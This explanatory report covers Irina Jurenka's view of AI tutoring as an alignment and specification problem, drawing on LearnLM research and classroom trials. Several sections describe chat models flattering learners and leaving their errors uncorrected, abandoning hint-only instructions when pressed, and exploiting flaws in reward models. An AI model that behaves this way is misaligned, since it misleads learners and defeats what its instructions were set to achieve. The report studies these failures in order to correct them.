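# Irina Jurenka on AI tutoring as an alignment and specification problem

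## Who Irina Jurenka is and what she argues

Irina Jurenka is a research director at Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, where she leads research on AI for education. Her team develops LearnLM, a family of models and capabilities for learning, and adds the same abilities to Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model. Her best-known work on the subject is *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education*, a long report on AI tutors. Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues (2024) argue there that developers train chat assistants to be helpful in a sense that can work against learning, and that good teaching is hard to put into instructions for a model.

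The hope is that such tutors will give every learner the individual attention that schools cannot afford. Jurenka and her co-authors cite estimates that, even before the COVID-19 pandemic, 53% of ten-year-olds in low- and middle-income countries lived in "learning poverty", meaning roughly that they could not read a simple text. In the United States, 40% of school district leaders described their teacher shortages as severe or very severe. Students adopted chat assistants early and use them heavily, though developers built most of them for general use.

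### From speech recognition to tutoring

Jurenka studied neuroscience and AI before turning to education. According to *Irina Jurenka*, her ASU+GSV Summit conference biography, she studied experimental psychology at Westminster University and then earned a doctorate in computational neuroscience at Oxford, where she researched how the auditory brain processes speech. At DeepMind she first worked on how an intelligent system should represent information, and later on reasoning in language models.

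Irina Higgins's biography for NeurIPS's *Invited Talk* is nearly identical to Jurenka's, so the research published under the name Higgins is very probably Jurenka's. Higgins's 2015 Oxford thesis, *Computational neuroscience of speech recognition*, describes a simulated network of spiking neurons that learned to recognise speech sounds across different speakers. The dblp bibliography *Irina Higgins* also lists a 2023 paper on making the logical reasoning of language models easier to interpret.

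Jurenka described her move into education on Class Disrupted, a podcast by Michael Horn and Diane Tavenner. In the episode, which Horn published in January 2026 as *DeepMind's Learnings in Developing an AI Tutor*, she said she had joined DeepMind ten years earlier, when it was small and "incredibly academic", and had started the education project about three years before the episode. In *Beyond the AI Inflection Point*, an AI for Education webinar from early 2026, she said the project had started three and a half years earlier, before ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022.

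She told Horn and Tavenner, "I actually don't think of myself as a learning scientist," and offered "beginner learning scientist" as an alternative. In the webinar, she said of her team, "We are not experts in pedagogy or learning science." Pedagogy here means the methods and judgements a teacher uses to help someone learn. Her team had hired one teacher, consulted another, and drawn on learning scientists inside and outside Google. She therefore speaks as an expert on what training does to a language model, but as a well-advised newcomer on what teachers do.

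### How developers make a chat assistant

Her argument depends on what "helpful" means during training, and that in turn depends on how developers build an assistant.

Developers begin with pre-training. A language model takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability to each word or word fragment that might come next. Developers run it over an enormous amount of text and adjust its billions of internal numbers so that the fragment that really came next receives a higher probability. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of writing, but it is not yet an assistant. If it is given a question from a worksheet, it may well continue with the next question instead of an answer.

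Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant with particular behaviour. It usually opens with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model further on example conversations that show the behaviour they want. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) typically follows. The model writes two or more responses to the same request, and human raters choose the better one. From many thousands of such choices developers train a second model, the reward model, to give every response a score, r. In the standard version the scores relate to the raters' choices by the formula

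P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Raters would be equally likely to pick either response if the scores are equal, and would pick response A about 88% of the time if it leads by two points. Developers then train the assistant towards responses with high scores. Because the reward model only approximates human judgement, the assistant can learn to exploit its mistakes, so developers normally subtract a penalty if the assistant moves too far from the fine-tuned model. More recent training adds other signals, such as ratings from other AI models and automatic checks of answers in mathematics and programming.

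In practice, then, a response is "helpful" if raters, following the developer's guidelines, prefer it to the alternatives. They usually judge it soon after reading it, by whether it does what the user asked, accurately and clearly. Ordinarily, nobody checks the next day whether the user can now solve a similar problem alone. A complete solution to a homework problem therefore tends to do well, and a hint that leaves the pupil with most of the work has to compete against it. Automatic checking also favours complete solutions, since it rewards the model for a correct answer without checking the pupil's.

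The method doesn't require this definition. A developer could ask experienced teachers to do the rating and tell them to prefer the response that would teach the most. Jurenka's criticism is therefore practical, because she objects to a choice of target that developers can change.

### The argument, step by step

Jurenka and her co-authors start by observing that the models behind most recent educational products are not explicitly trained for pedagogy. Developers optimise them for helpfulness instead. The authors cite several works for this, including the technical report on Gemini 1.0, the model they went on to modify, so the criticism covers Google's own product as well as its competitors'.

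They then claim that this definition of helpfulness "may often be at odds with pedagogy and learning". A student who gets the answer to an assignment can miss the practice it was meant to provide. Ready access to expert-looking information can also produce an illusion of mastery, in which students believe they have learned something before they have. The claim is rightly cautious, because someone who needs a quick translation wants the translation, and a student checking a date may need only the date. The conflict arises when the user's purpose is to learn, which a model often cannot infer from the request.

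Some students who want to learn would ask for hints instead of answers. In early interviews, Jurenka and colleagues found that three adults taking an online Python course did not want a tutor to give too much away, because they took pride in doing things themselves. But these were volunteers interested in programming for its own sake, and a pupil with a deadline and no such interest is less likely to ask for hints. Relying on students to ask also assumes that novices know what kind of help they need, and working that out is part of a teacher's job.

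The authors think good AI tutors had not already appeared mainly because it is hard to turn teachers' intuitions into prompts and there is a lack of good ways to evaluate the result. Both problems are harder because educators and researchers don't agree on what excellent teaching is. For example, one principle the authors drew from conversations with educators is "Do not give away solutions prematurely." A teacher judges what is premature by how long the pupil has tried, what the pupil already knows and how close the pupil is to giving up. A model given only that sentence has to judge all of this from a few lines of typed conversation.

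Measurement matters because engineers improve a model by trying changes and keeping those that raise a score, a process they call hill-climbing. Without a credible score for teaching, they cannot tell an improvement from a change of style. The difficulties of defining and measuring good teaching should outlast the difficulty with prompts. A more capable model may make better use of a rough instruction, but someone must still decide what counts as good teaching and check that learners receive it.

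The authors conclude from these claims that a tutor needs its own target, data and tests. To define the target, they held workshops with 60 learners, mainly university students, and 34 educators, mostly secondary-school teachers of science and mathematics subjects, all in the United Kingdom. They also interviewed six teachers and academics. They then assembled new training datasets and used them to fine-tune Gemini 1.0 into a tutor named LearnLM-Tutor. To test it, they devised seven benchmarks, some automatic and some relying on human judges. The judges preferred LearnLM-Tutor to Gemini 1.0 with a tutoring prompt on a number of measures.

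The conclusion is less secure than the claims before it. If prompts fail because teachers' knowledge is hard to put into words, it makes sense to fine-tune on examples, which can show what nobody has managed to state. But this difficulty might shrink as models get better at following loose descriptions. A good prompt could then be enough, and a separate training programme would add little. Jurenka's team has a professional stake in fine-tuning being needed, so results are needed to settle the question.

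### Where alignment and specification come in

This argument involves two problems that AI researchers call alignment and specification. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system serve the interests and intentions of the people it is meant for. Specification is the problem of stating what the system should do, through instructions, examples or a reward, precisely enough that it does what is meant. Many researchers treat specification as part of alignment, but this report separates them because either can fail alone. A company might sincerely want pupils to learn but write an instruction that makes the tutor withhold every answer, even from a child in tears. Another might perfectly specify a service that gives pupils answers and still serve the wrong interest.

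The conflict between helpfulness and learning is an alignment problem, and a slightly unusual one. Discussions of alignment often focus on conflicts between the user and the developer or society. In tutoring, the conflict can be within one person, who wants the answer tonight but also wants to pass the exam in June. Defining good teaching and writing it into a prompt is a specification problem. Measurement is part of both problems. Developers use it to find out whether the learner has benefited, and once they train a model against a measure, that measure becomes part of the specification, including any flaws it has.

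"Alignment problem" and "specification problem" describe Jurenka's view but are not her own phrases. The summary of her Class Disrupted interview mentions the challenge of "aligning AI tutoring with the learning sciences", but the wording is Horn's. Jurenka and her co-authors do write that developers should involve learners, teachers and others so that educational systems "align with their needs, values, and aspirations", which is close to the general definition of alignment.

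Jurenka came closest to stating the whole argument herself during the AI for Education webinar. She said her team saw early on that language models could affect education in very different ways, and that the team needed to do technical work to "ensure that it actually did the right thing". It first had to understand good pedagogy, which proved "much more complex than any of us, I think, had originally expected". Then it had to work out how to bring that pedagogy to the models and how to evaluate whether the team was doing a good job. She and her co-authors had named the same three difficulties of definition, implementation and measurement in 2024.

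### Dependence, control and the place of teachers

Between the 2024 report and the two appearances of early 2026, Jurenka took part in two other podcasts. Google DeepMind released *AI in the Classroom with Irina Jurenka*, a conversation with the mathematician Hannah Fry, on 23 October 2024. She was also one of three Google guests, with Muktha Ananda and Markus Kunesch, on Ed-Technical's *How & why did Google build an education specific LLM?* That episode probably dates from late 2024, since Google recommended the series in its announcement of a LearnLM report when Gemini 2.0 was new. The hosts, Libby Hills and Owen Henkel, introduced the episode by saying that developers design standard language models as helpful assistants, not teachers, and that fine-tuning had given LearnLM teaching behaviours that prompts alone could not achieve. The wording is the hosts', though both statements fit Jurenka's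 published argument.

In most of this material, Jurenka worries that students will become dependent on AI. According to a paraphrase in OneCerebral's newsletter *AI in EdTech*, she told Fry that students who rely too much on AI for answers can gain a false sense of mastery. In the 2026 webinar, she named cognitive offloading, or handing mental work over to a tool, as a source of the bad outcomes her team hoped to avoid. Teachers in the British workshops had also feared that learners would come to depend on AI and lose their autonomy. These statements describe risks, and trials with students are needed to find out how often the harm occurs.

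In OneCerebral's paraphrase, Jurenka argues that no single strategy works for every student, so teachers should be able to adapt a tutor to their own style and the cultural setting of the subject. The example given is history lessons on sensitive topics. This eases part of the specification problem, because Google no longer has to choose one account of good teaching for every classroom. But it leaves another part to teachers, who must now put into words the intuitions that Jurenka and her co-authors found hard to verbalise.

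An earlier experiment avoided some of that burden by working closely with one teacher, Daniel Shiffman of New York University. Google developers built a programming assistant, ShiffBot, around his teaching. They interviewed him and his students, observed his classes, connected the model to his video lessons and had it imitate his teaching style. Jurenka and colleagues adopted the project's guiding principles for LearnLM-Tutor but did not have it imitate Shiffman's personality or style. Few teachers can expect a team of engineers to study their lessons, so a tutor for general use has to take its direction from something much shorter. This is usually a system instruction, which is text from a developer or teacher that sets the model's behaviour before the learner writes anything.

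Jurenka presents the AI tutor as support for teachers, not a replacement for them. The 2024 report describes a good tutor as a way to multiply teachers' impact and lighten their workload, and the educators in its workshops expected that people would always have a role in teaching. By the newsletter's account, she told Fry that students may be more comfortable asking questions of an AI than of a person, but that this comfort can create a false sense of connection, so a tutor should remain recognisably a tool. Horn summarises her closing hope on Class Disrupted as a thoughtful blend of technology with human teachers, whose role he calls irreplaceable.

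In the webinar she called AI a powerful tool and said that "it can be great or it can be not so great", depending on how people use it. In the same answer she said technologists share responsibility with educators. Her longer argument, however, places much of the responsibility on developers, because how they train a model determines what a pupil gets when they type in a homework question with no further instructions.

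## Why default chat behaviour teaches poorly

A chat assistant can fail a pupil with a homework question in two ways. It can give the answer, so the pupil never does the work the question was for. It can also accept the pupil's mistake, so the pupil goes on believing it. Jurenka and colleagues describe both failures in an appendix on why prompting a general model so often produces a poor tutor. The two can occur together, but developers can fix one without fixing the other.

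### Giving the answer

In one problem from a high school in Turkey, the pupil must find the line through the point (−2, 3) that is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The teacher wants the pupil to remember that parallel lines have equal slopes, work out that the slope here is 2/3, put it into the formula for a line and simplify the result, and has no use for the equation itself. An assistant that replies "2x − 3y + 13 = 0" answers correctly but takes away the pupil's chance to practise those steps.

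Jurenka and colleagues trace this behaviour to training for helpfulness. They write that models trained this way "naturally tend to give away the answer very quickly". Training also favours answering a request in a single reply, so models ask few follow-up questions and tend to put everything relevant into one long message. Human tutors usually lead the conversation and ask more questions than the learner does.

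The 2024 report warns of an "illusion of mastery", which probably arises because a clear solution is so easy to follow that pupils can think they could have produced it themselves. They may then stop studying, whereas a pupil who is stuck knows there is more to learn.

### Accepting a mistake

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or praise the user at the expense of accuracy. A sycophantic tutor can ask questions and offer encouragement without giving away answers, yet still leave the learner's wrong belief uncorrected. According to Jurenka and colleagues, models that tend to agree with the user often struggle to identify the learner's mistake and give useful feedback on it. Without criticism, learners cannot judge their progress realistically and may stop looking for the information they lack.

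Sycophancy can also lead a tutor back to giving answers. Learners can get it to stop teaching, sometimes without meaning to, because the model tends so strongly to go along with them. A tutor instructed to give only hints may do so the first time a learner asks for the answer, then give the answer on the third request.

The evidence in the appendix comes from early chat models. Its authors warned that models were continuously improving, including at following prompts, and that many of the results might no longer hold by publication.

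### How approval can produce both

Training on people's preferences can turn a mild preference into a fixed habit. Suppose raters compare a full solution with a hint and choose the solution 70% of the time. Under the standard formula for reward scores, the solution then leads by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points. If β is the strength of the penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model, ideal training multiplies the odds of a solution over a hint by

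e^(0.85/β)

With β at 0.25, a model that started out giving solutions and hints equally often would end up giving solutions about 97% of the time. I invented these numbers to illustrate how training can make an assistant almost always do something that nearly a third of raters' choices went against.

The same arithmetic applies if raters prefer praise to correction, which is most likely when they don't know the subject well enough to see the error. Better ratings should reduce this sycophancy, because expert raters who check facts will mark down a reply that praises a false statement. But they have no such reason to mark down a correct solution, which answers the question better than a hint does, so even perfectly accurate ratings could train an assistant to do pupils' homework.

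Approval is probably only part of the explanation. Jurenka and colleagues also point out that the internet text used in pre-training contains little high-quality teaching, so a model has few good tutors to imitate. Because they used no reinforcement learning in their own tutor, their experiments cannot separate the effect of the reward from that of the text.

The reward could instead be based on what the learner gains. The report mentions the possibility of scoring a whole conversation by how well it helped the learner reach a goal, though the only RLHF methods its team knew of in 2024 scored single replies. Even a whole-conversation score would cover only what happens during the chat. Measuring learning requires giving the learner a new problem later, without the assistant. That result takes time to get and is noisy, because sleep, lessons and friends also affect it, and it is hard to tell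 which reply helped. A rating of the latest reply is easy to collect and available immediately.

### The dissolved salt

One example exchange in the 2024 report shows both failures. Table salt (sodium chloride) separates in water into positively charged sodium ions and negatively charged chloride ions, but the learner has the charges reversed.

Gemini 1.0, running with a tutoring prompt, began its reply with "Great!" and told the learner that they seemed to understand the basics well. It then asked them to explain in their own words what happens when salt dissolves. LearnLM-Tutor replied that sodium loses its one valence electron (the electron in its outermost shell) to chlorine, which makes sodium positive and chlorine negative. It then asked what else the learner knew about the process. A second language model, acting as an automatic grader, scored Gemini 1.0 at 0 and LearnLM-Tutor at 1.

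Gemini's reply leaves the learner with the wrong charges and compliments the learner on them. It still looks much like teaching because it is warm, asks an open question and doesn't reveal the answer, so a rater who has forgotten some chemistry might well prefer it.

LearnLM-Tutor avoided the sycophancy but did the learner's thinking by stating both charges and the reason for them. The grader did not penalise this because its task was to check whether the tutor addressed the misconception, and the team used a separate measure for whether it revealed the answer. The reply also left the cause of the mistake unknown. The learner may believe that sodium gains an electron, may know that it loses one but expect a loss to make it negative, or may have swapped two words. Asking what happens to sodium's outer electron, and what charge an electron carries, would have distinguished these possibilities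 and left the learner to work out the rest.

This is only one exchange, chosen as an illustration, but the automatic graders also scored LearnLM-Tutor above Gemini 1.0 for guiding learners towards the answer, on average across the whole test set. Telling the learner was not obviously wrong in this exchange, because they would have lost nothing from a quick correction if they had only swapped two words.

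### When struggle helps

The case for hints rests on productive struggle, meaning effort on a problem just beyond one's present ability that leads to learning. The psychologist Robert Bjork coined the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that make practice harder but improve later memory. Examples include recalling a fact instead of rereading it, and spreading practice over several days instead of doing it all in one evening. Students often do worse during such practice but better on a later test, so their performance in practice can be a misleading guide to how much they are learning.

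The learning scientist Manu Kapur went further with "productive failure", in which students attempt a problem before anyone teaches them the method. His students mostly failed, but after the lesson they often understood the method better than students who were taught it first. This is probably because the attempt shows students what they don't know, which gives them something to listen for. Productive failure still requires the lesson, which a tutor leaves out if it lets a student fail and then just asks another question.

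Research on worked examples has found that beginners often learn more from studying complete solutions than from trying to solve the same problems themselves, because searching for a method takes up the attention they need to understand it. This advantage shrinks as they gain skill and can eventually reverse. So the full solution an assistant gives by default may be good teaching for someone who has never seen the method, provided they study it and then try another problem alone.

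Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who studied computer tutors for mathematics, named this choice between giving and withholding help the "assistance dilemma". LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma*, a page from a learning-science research centre, calls it "a central battleground of the education wars" between supporters of direct instruction and supporters of discovery. According to the page, neither side will prove simply right, and researchers need to find the best level of help for a given goal and state of knowledge. This rules out both "always answer" and "never answer" as policies for an AI tutor, which has to find out what the learner already knows.

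### What controlled trials have found

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested unrestricted help in the Turkish high school whose line problem appears above, in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025). According to their working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, they ran four 90-minute sessions in each of about fifty classes in autumn 2023, with nearly a thousand students in grades 9 to 11.

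In every session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised on set problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. The researchers randomly assigned classes to three conditions, which differed only in the practice period. The control classes had their notes and textbooks. A second group also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT, running on OpenAI's GPT-4. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with instructions to give hints but never the full solution. Its prompt also contained the correct solution and teachers' advice on common mistakes.

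The table gives average scores out of 1, adding the estimated effect of each tool to the average of the control classes.

| Condition | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| GPT Base | 0.42 (48% higher) | 0.27 (17% lower) |
| GPT Tutor | 0.65 (127% higher) | 0.32 (no detectable difference) |

The exam scores show that students with textbooks learned more than students with GPT Base. The difference was about a fifth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores are spread. A developer who looked only at the practice scores would conclude instead that GPT Base was a success.

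Bastani and colleagues found good evidence that students had copied answers from GPT Base. The students' most common message to it was "What is the answer?" When the researchers asked it that question ten times for each of 57 practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. Its reasoning errors lowered students' scores on the practice problems but had no detectable effect on their scores on the matching exam problems. If students had been studying the solutions, the faulty methods should have lowered their exam scores too. This also suggests a more accurate model would not remove the harm, since wrong answers do not seem to have caused it.

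Two details of the design matter for Jurenka's argument. The prompt for GPT Base told the model that its goal was to tutor a student, but also to follow the student's instructions carefully, and students mostly asked for the answer. Practice scores also counted towards final grades, as homework often does, so students had a reason to get the right answer by any means.

The students misjudged how the tools had affected them. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam when they had not. This is close to the illusion of mastery that the 2024 report warned of, and it is one reason a learner's approval is a poor measure of learning.

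GPT Tutor prevented most of the harm but produced no gain over a textbook. Its prompt combined hints with correct solutions and teachers' advice, so the trial cannot show how much of the protection came from withholding answers. The trial also took place in only one school, with the exam right after the practice.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports similar harm in adults. The researchers gave online volunteers a series of fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, supplied with each solution, until the researchers removed it without warning for the last three problems. In the second and better controlled of their fraction experiments, which analysed 585 people, those who had had the assistant solved 71% of the final problems, against 77% for those who had worked alone, even though the assistant's help had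 been accurate.

Most of the fall was among the 61% of assistant users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. Their pay also did not depend on correct answers, and people with a course to pass might have tried harder. The paper describes current assistants as "short-term collaborators" that help in the moment without regard for the long-term effect on the person, much like Jurenka's complaint. Observational data from a commercial mathematics platform are consistent with these results. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers nearly three years after ChatGPT's release and links generative AI to less time on problems and less knowledge gained.

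The most serious challenge comes from Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students in half of the lab sessions could use ordinary ChatGPT, with no tutoring prompt. These students scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher than the rest on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards. A week later they were still 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) ahead, though this difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some students, more of them in the ChatGPT group, broke the rules on the first test, but nobody did on the second.

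These students also showed no illusion of mastery. They rated their own knowledge no higher than the control group rated theirs, although they had learned more. When Contractor and Reyes asked them how much AI had helped, they estimated 3 points, close to the measured effect. Students without access imagined a gain of more than 25 points.

The task probably explains much of the difference from the Turkish trial. Asking ChatGPT how gene editing works gives a student the material they are meant to learn, while asking it for the equation of a line lets them skip the exercise. At Middlebury, 61% of those who used ChatGPT used it purely as a tutor, mainly to explain concepts, and 9% used it purely to do the work for them. The 9% handed in much better essays in the first session, but they had lost that advantage a week later, when they wrote without help. This is weak evidence alone, because the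 group was tiny and its members chose how to use ChatGPT. However, Contractor and Reyes also reviewed six experiments that steered randomly chosen learners towards better uses of the same tool, and later test scores rose in four.

They also compared their result with 14 other studies of AI and learning, which showed an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations. "Default chat teaches poorly" is therefore too strong as a general claim. Default chat can explain things well to someone who wants an explanation, but it does little to stop someone from skipping the exercise. The trials support Jurenka and her co-authors on that narrower point.

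### When a tutor holds back too much

Making a tutor withhold answers and praise can also go wrong, as the LearnLM team learned. When Jurenka and colleagues compared the final LearnLM-Tutor with earlier versions, teachers rated it better on most criteria but worse on "Guides to Answer", which measures whether the tutor avoids giving answers away too quickly. The developers had deliberately steered the model away from guiding because users complained that earlier versions asked unnecessary questions, which frustrated them and slowed their learning. Ratings for asking questions appropriately rose significantly over the same period. Jurenka and colleagues describe the two criteria as naturally opposed, an example of the assistance dilemma.

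The team had similar trouble with praise. Expert raters tended to find LearnLM-Tutor better than Gemini 1.0 at identifying mistakes but worse at identifying successes. Neither difference was statistically significant, but LearnLM-Tutor was also worse at recognising correct solutions in an automatic test on mathematics problems. The team suggests that its work against sycophancy may have unintentionally reduced praise that learners had earned. This matters for learning as well as morale, because a pupil who gets a step right by a hesitant guess needs to hear that it was right.

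Training a tutor to be encouraging carries the opposite risk. In many of the team's example conversations, the tutor responded warmly to learners' questions to encourage them to ask more. Early versions of the model then began complimenting harmful questions before declining to answer them. In an automatic test, the first version did this 73% of the time, and the team had to use filtered data and extra safety training to reduce this to 2%. In both cases, the model had learned how often to praise without learning well enough when praise was deserved.

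Learners want more than answers. The three Python learners who took pride in doing things themselves also asked for small steps and frequent checks on their knowledge. One of Daniel Shiffman's students liked ShiffBot because it "doesn't disrupt the learning process". A learner with these preferences may still type "What is the answer?" late in the evening with four problems left, and an assistant given only the latest message will follow that request over the learner's own goal.

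Jurenka and colleagues note that social norms keep a pupil talking to a human teacher long enough for the teacher to answer a question with another question, whereas people feel comfortable demanding a direct answer from an AI system or walking away. An AI tutor that withholds the answer for too long may send the learner to an ordinary assistant instead.

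## How to tell a model what good teaching is

Developers can use written instructions, example conversations or a reward for good replies to tell an AI tutor when to help and when to hold back. Jurenka's team tried instructions first, then switched to examples in its 2024 report. By the end of that year it had returned to instructions, this time with a model trained to follow them.

### Writing instructions

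Prompting is the easiest and most popular method. Jurenka and colleagues report that 25 of 33 papers at a 2023 workshop on generative AI for education used it. They quote a prompt in which Ethan Mollick and Lilach Mollick tell the model to introduce itself as a tutor, ask one question at a time and wait for the reply.

Their main objection is that whoever writes the prompt must put into words what the tutor should do, what it should avoid, when each rule applies, and every exception. A developer might tell the tutor to reveal an answer after three failed attempts, then need an exception for a pupil who is only guessing and another for one who has never seen the method. They compare prompted tutors with intelligent tutoring systems, the older rule-based programs that took 200 to 300 hours to build for each hour of teaching. A prompt is much quicker to write and covers far more situations,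 but it still contains only the knowledge of teaching that someone has managed to put into words.

They also found prompts unreliable. A prompt could easily get a model to ask for a learner's school grade and choose suitable vocabulary, but most pedagogy proved too nuanced to explain in a prompt. They concluded that prompting can change only so much of the behavior a model learns in training.

Results from newer models have weakened that last claim. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) had models tutor a simulated student in 100 situations taken from real tutoring sessions, first with a plain prompt and then with one that stated the criteria a judge model would use to score the tutoring. With the criteria, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 raised its score for pressing the student to reason rigorously from 0.48 to 0.92 out of 1, and its score for not helping too much from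 0.67 to 0.97. On the same two measures, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash improved from 0.31 to 0.83 and from 0.75 to 0.94.

The test overstates how well prompting works, because the models had seen the marking scheme. Still, a prompt can evidently now change a model's teaching a great deal once somebody has written the criteria. Writing the criteria may also be easier than the 2024 report implied. Jurenka and her co-authors had themselves found it easier to prompt a model to judge teaching than to teach, partly because they could split judging into narrow questions.

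### Showing examples

Supervised fine-tuning lets developers use examples to show a model what they can't put into words, provided the examples are good. Jurenka and colleagues knew of only four openly available datasets of human tutoring, all with serious limitations, so they made five of their own.

- Human tutoring: the team paid teaching experts to tutor learners by text chat for 45 minutes about an educational video, and collected 100 conversations.
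- Role-play: one language model played the learner and another the tutor. When the learner model was about to make a mistake, the system told the tutor model, so that it knew there was an error to find. Researchers then filtered and edited the results.
- GSM8k dialogue: the team turned school mathematics problems with human-written solutions into conversations. The tutor presented each step as a question, and a model wrote the learner's right and wrong replies.
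- Golden conversations: teachers helped to write a small number of model lessons, each with a learner persona and a list of teaching behaviours to include. The team used AI to draft some of the replies.
- Safety: these examples showed how a tutor should handle harmful requests.

The team trained five successive models on different mixtures. The table gives experts' average ratings of single replies, out of 1. PaLM 2 was the Google model that preceded Gemini.

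| Model | Base model | Fine-tuning data | Pedagogy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | PaLM 2 | Human tutoring | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| M1 | PaLM 2 | Human tutoring, role-play | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| M2 | PaLM 2 | Role-play, GSM8k, a tenth of the golden conversations | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| M3 | PaLM 2 | Role-play, GSM8k, all golden conversations, most safety data | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| M4 (LearnLM-Tutor) | Gemini 1.0 | As M3, with golden conversations counted double and all safety data | 0.94 | 0.93 |

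The big improvement in pedagogy came with M2, when the team dropped the human transcripts and added two new datasets. Because the team made these changes together, the ratings cannot show how much each contributed.

The paper gives several reasons why the transcripts helped so little. Tutors and learners found strict turn-taking unnatural, so the team let them send messages at any time, and replies ended up out of order. People also discussed their payment and the study's website, and some of the experts were not very good at tutoring by text. Of the remaining data, the more human examples were best for style, such as when to encourage a learner or pause. The more synthetic ones filled gaps in substance, such as how to identify and correct a mistake.

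Cleaner transcripts would not have solved everything, because human tutors can do things a text-only AI tutor can't, such as seeing that a pupil is frustrated, remembering last week's lesson and pointing to a shared diagram. Human tutors also often talked about their own feelings and experiences, which a model should not learn to claim. The authors therefore wanted examples suited to a text-only tutor, even where a good human teacher would do something else.

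### The comparison with Gemini 1.0

Learners did not rate LearnLM-Tutor much higher than Gemini 1.0 with the Mollicks' tutoring prompt. After 45-minute sessions, 27 learners rated LearnLM-Tutor and 33 rated Gemini on seven questions. The only statistically significant difference was that LearnLM-Tutor's learners felt more confident that they could independently apply what they had learned. Students in the Turkish trial misjudged their own learning, so this confidence is weak evidence that LearnLM-Tutor's learners could do so.

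Teaching experts saw a clearer difference when they compared pairs of conversations in which the same person had role-played the same learner with each tutor. Across 189 rankings, they significantly preferred LearnLM-Tutor on four of five questions: its overall tutoring, its resemblance to an excellent human tutor, its understanding of the student and the help it gave. They had no preference on accuracy.

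These results cannot show how much the fine-tuning itself added, because LearnLM-Tutor ran with the team's own prompt. Jurenka and colleagues explain that they designed this prompt to work with their training data and could not use it directly with Gemini 1.0.

The advantage also shrank when the team moved to a stronger base model. M3 had far outperformed PaLM 2 on many measures, but M4, which differed from M3 mainly in its base model, had a much smaller lead over prompted Gemini 1.0. This is consistent with general progress gradually making the separate training less necessary. The team acknowledged this, writing that their ultimate goal might be to make future versions of Gemini teach well rather than to create a new model.

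Jurenka and her colleagues had reason to expect more from fine-tuning, because LearnLM-Tutor had no reinforcement learning aimed at teaching, which they considered the most promising ingredient. But preferences about teaching are hard to collect. Several replies may be equally good, so raters can disagree without any of them being wrong, and it is unclear whether to ask learners, teachers or both.

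On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, agreement among the team's raters was about 0.66 on whether a reply explained concepts clearly, but close to 0 on whether the tutor monitored the student's motivation. A reward model trained on ratings as inconsistent as those for motivation would learn mostly noise.

### Training a model to follow teaching instructions

The LearnLM Team changed its approach in *LearnLM* (December 2024). *LearnLM* lists its core contributors, including Jurenka, alphabetically and does not credit the new approach to anyone in particular.

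The team had meanwhile heard from schools, companies and government agencies, and held more than 20 follow-up interviews. It concluded that ideal tutoring was "prohibitively difficult to define" across so many ages, subjects, cultures and products, and that good behaviour in one setting could be wrong in another. Fine-tuning a separate model for each use was too expensive when base models were improving so quickly. Developers most wanted a model that would obey their instructions even when a student tried to get round them. The team's solution, which it called pedagogical instruction following, was to train the model to follow system instructions that describe the teaching wanted.

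In one of the team's test scenarios, a student on a beginners' Python course has written a program to count vowels, consonants, and upper- and lower-case letters. Given "Am I a better coder than Steve Jobs?", it reports 9 vowels and 27 consonants instead of 11 and 17, because it counts capital vowels, spaces and the question mark as consonants. The student pastes in the code and asks "Why doesn't this work?", hoping for a quick fix.

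The system instruction tells the model that it is a teaching assistant on the course. It describes the assignment, asks for short, encouraging replies that suit the student's current understanding, and forbids giving the solution or the code. It also contains two threats to fire the model, one for being long-winded and one for giving too much away.

A tutor could follow the instruction by suggesting that the student run the program on a single question mark. But the instruction does not define "too much information" or cover what to do if the student replies "I don't know" three times, so the model has to work out both.

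To train it, the team began every example conversation with a different system instruction describing the teaching in that conversation. Fine-tuning then raises

P(tutor's reply | system instruction, conversation so far)

A model learns to ignore a vague instruction such as "be a good tutor" because the instruction does little to help it predict the reply. It learns to use a specific instruction that helps it predict whether a hint or a full explanation comes next.

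The team then used reinforcement learning from human feedback, asking raters to judge how well replies followed the instruction. The team found this significantly more effective than supervised fine-tuning, because the ratings captured subtle differences in how a model interpreted its instructions over a long conversation. Whether a reply followed an instruction is also easier to judge, since two teachers who disagree about the value of hints can still agree that a tutor broke a rule against giving the code.

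Finally, the team mixed its data into Gemini's own post-training instead of adding a separate stage afterwards. The teaching behaviour depends on the system instruction, so it need not conflict with Gemini's usual behaviour, and the model is less likely to lose its other skills. Some of the improvements went into Gemini 2.0. But this method does little to make the model teach when nobody has instructed it to. A pupil who types a homework question into an ordinary chat window could still get the default behaviour that Jurenka and her co-authors had criticised.

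### What experts thought of the new model

The LearnLM Team tested the result in three stages. It wrote 49 scenarios like the Python one. Experienced tutors then role-played the learner in each, once with LearnLM and once with another model, without knowing which was which. A separate group of experts read the conversations and compared the two models. The paper gives the number of role-players as both 186 and 168, and the number of reviewers as both 248 and 228. The role-players produced 2,360 conversations, and the reviewers produced 10,192 assessments.

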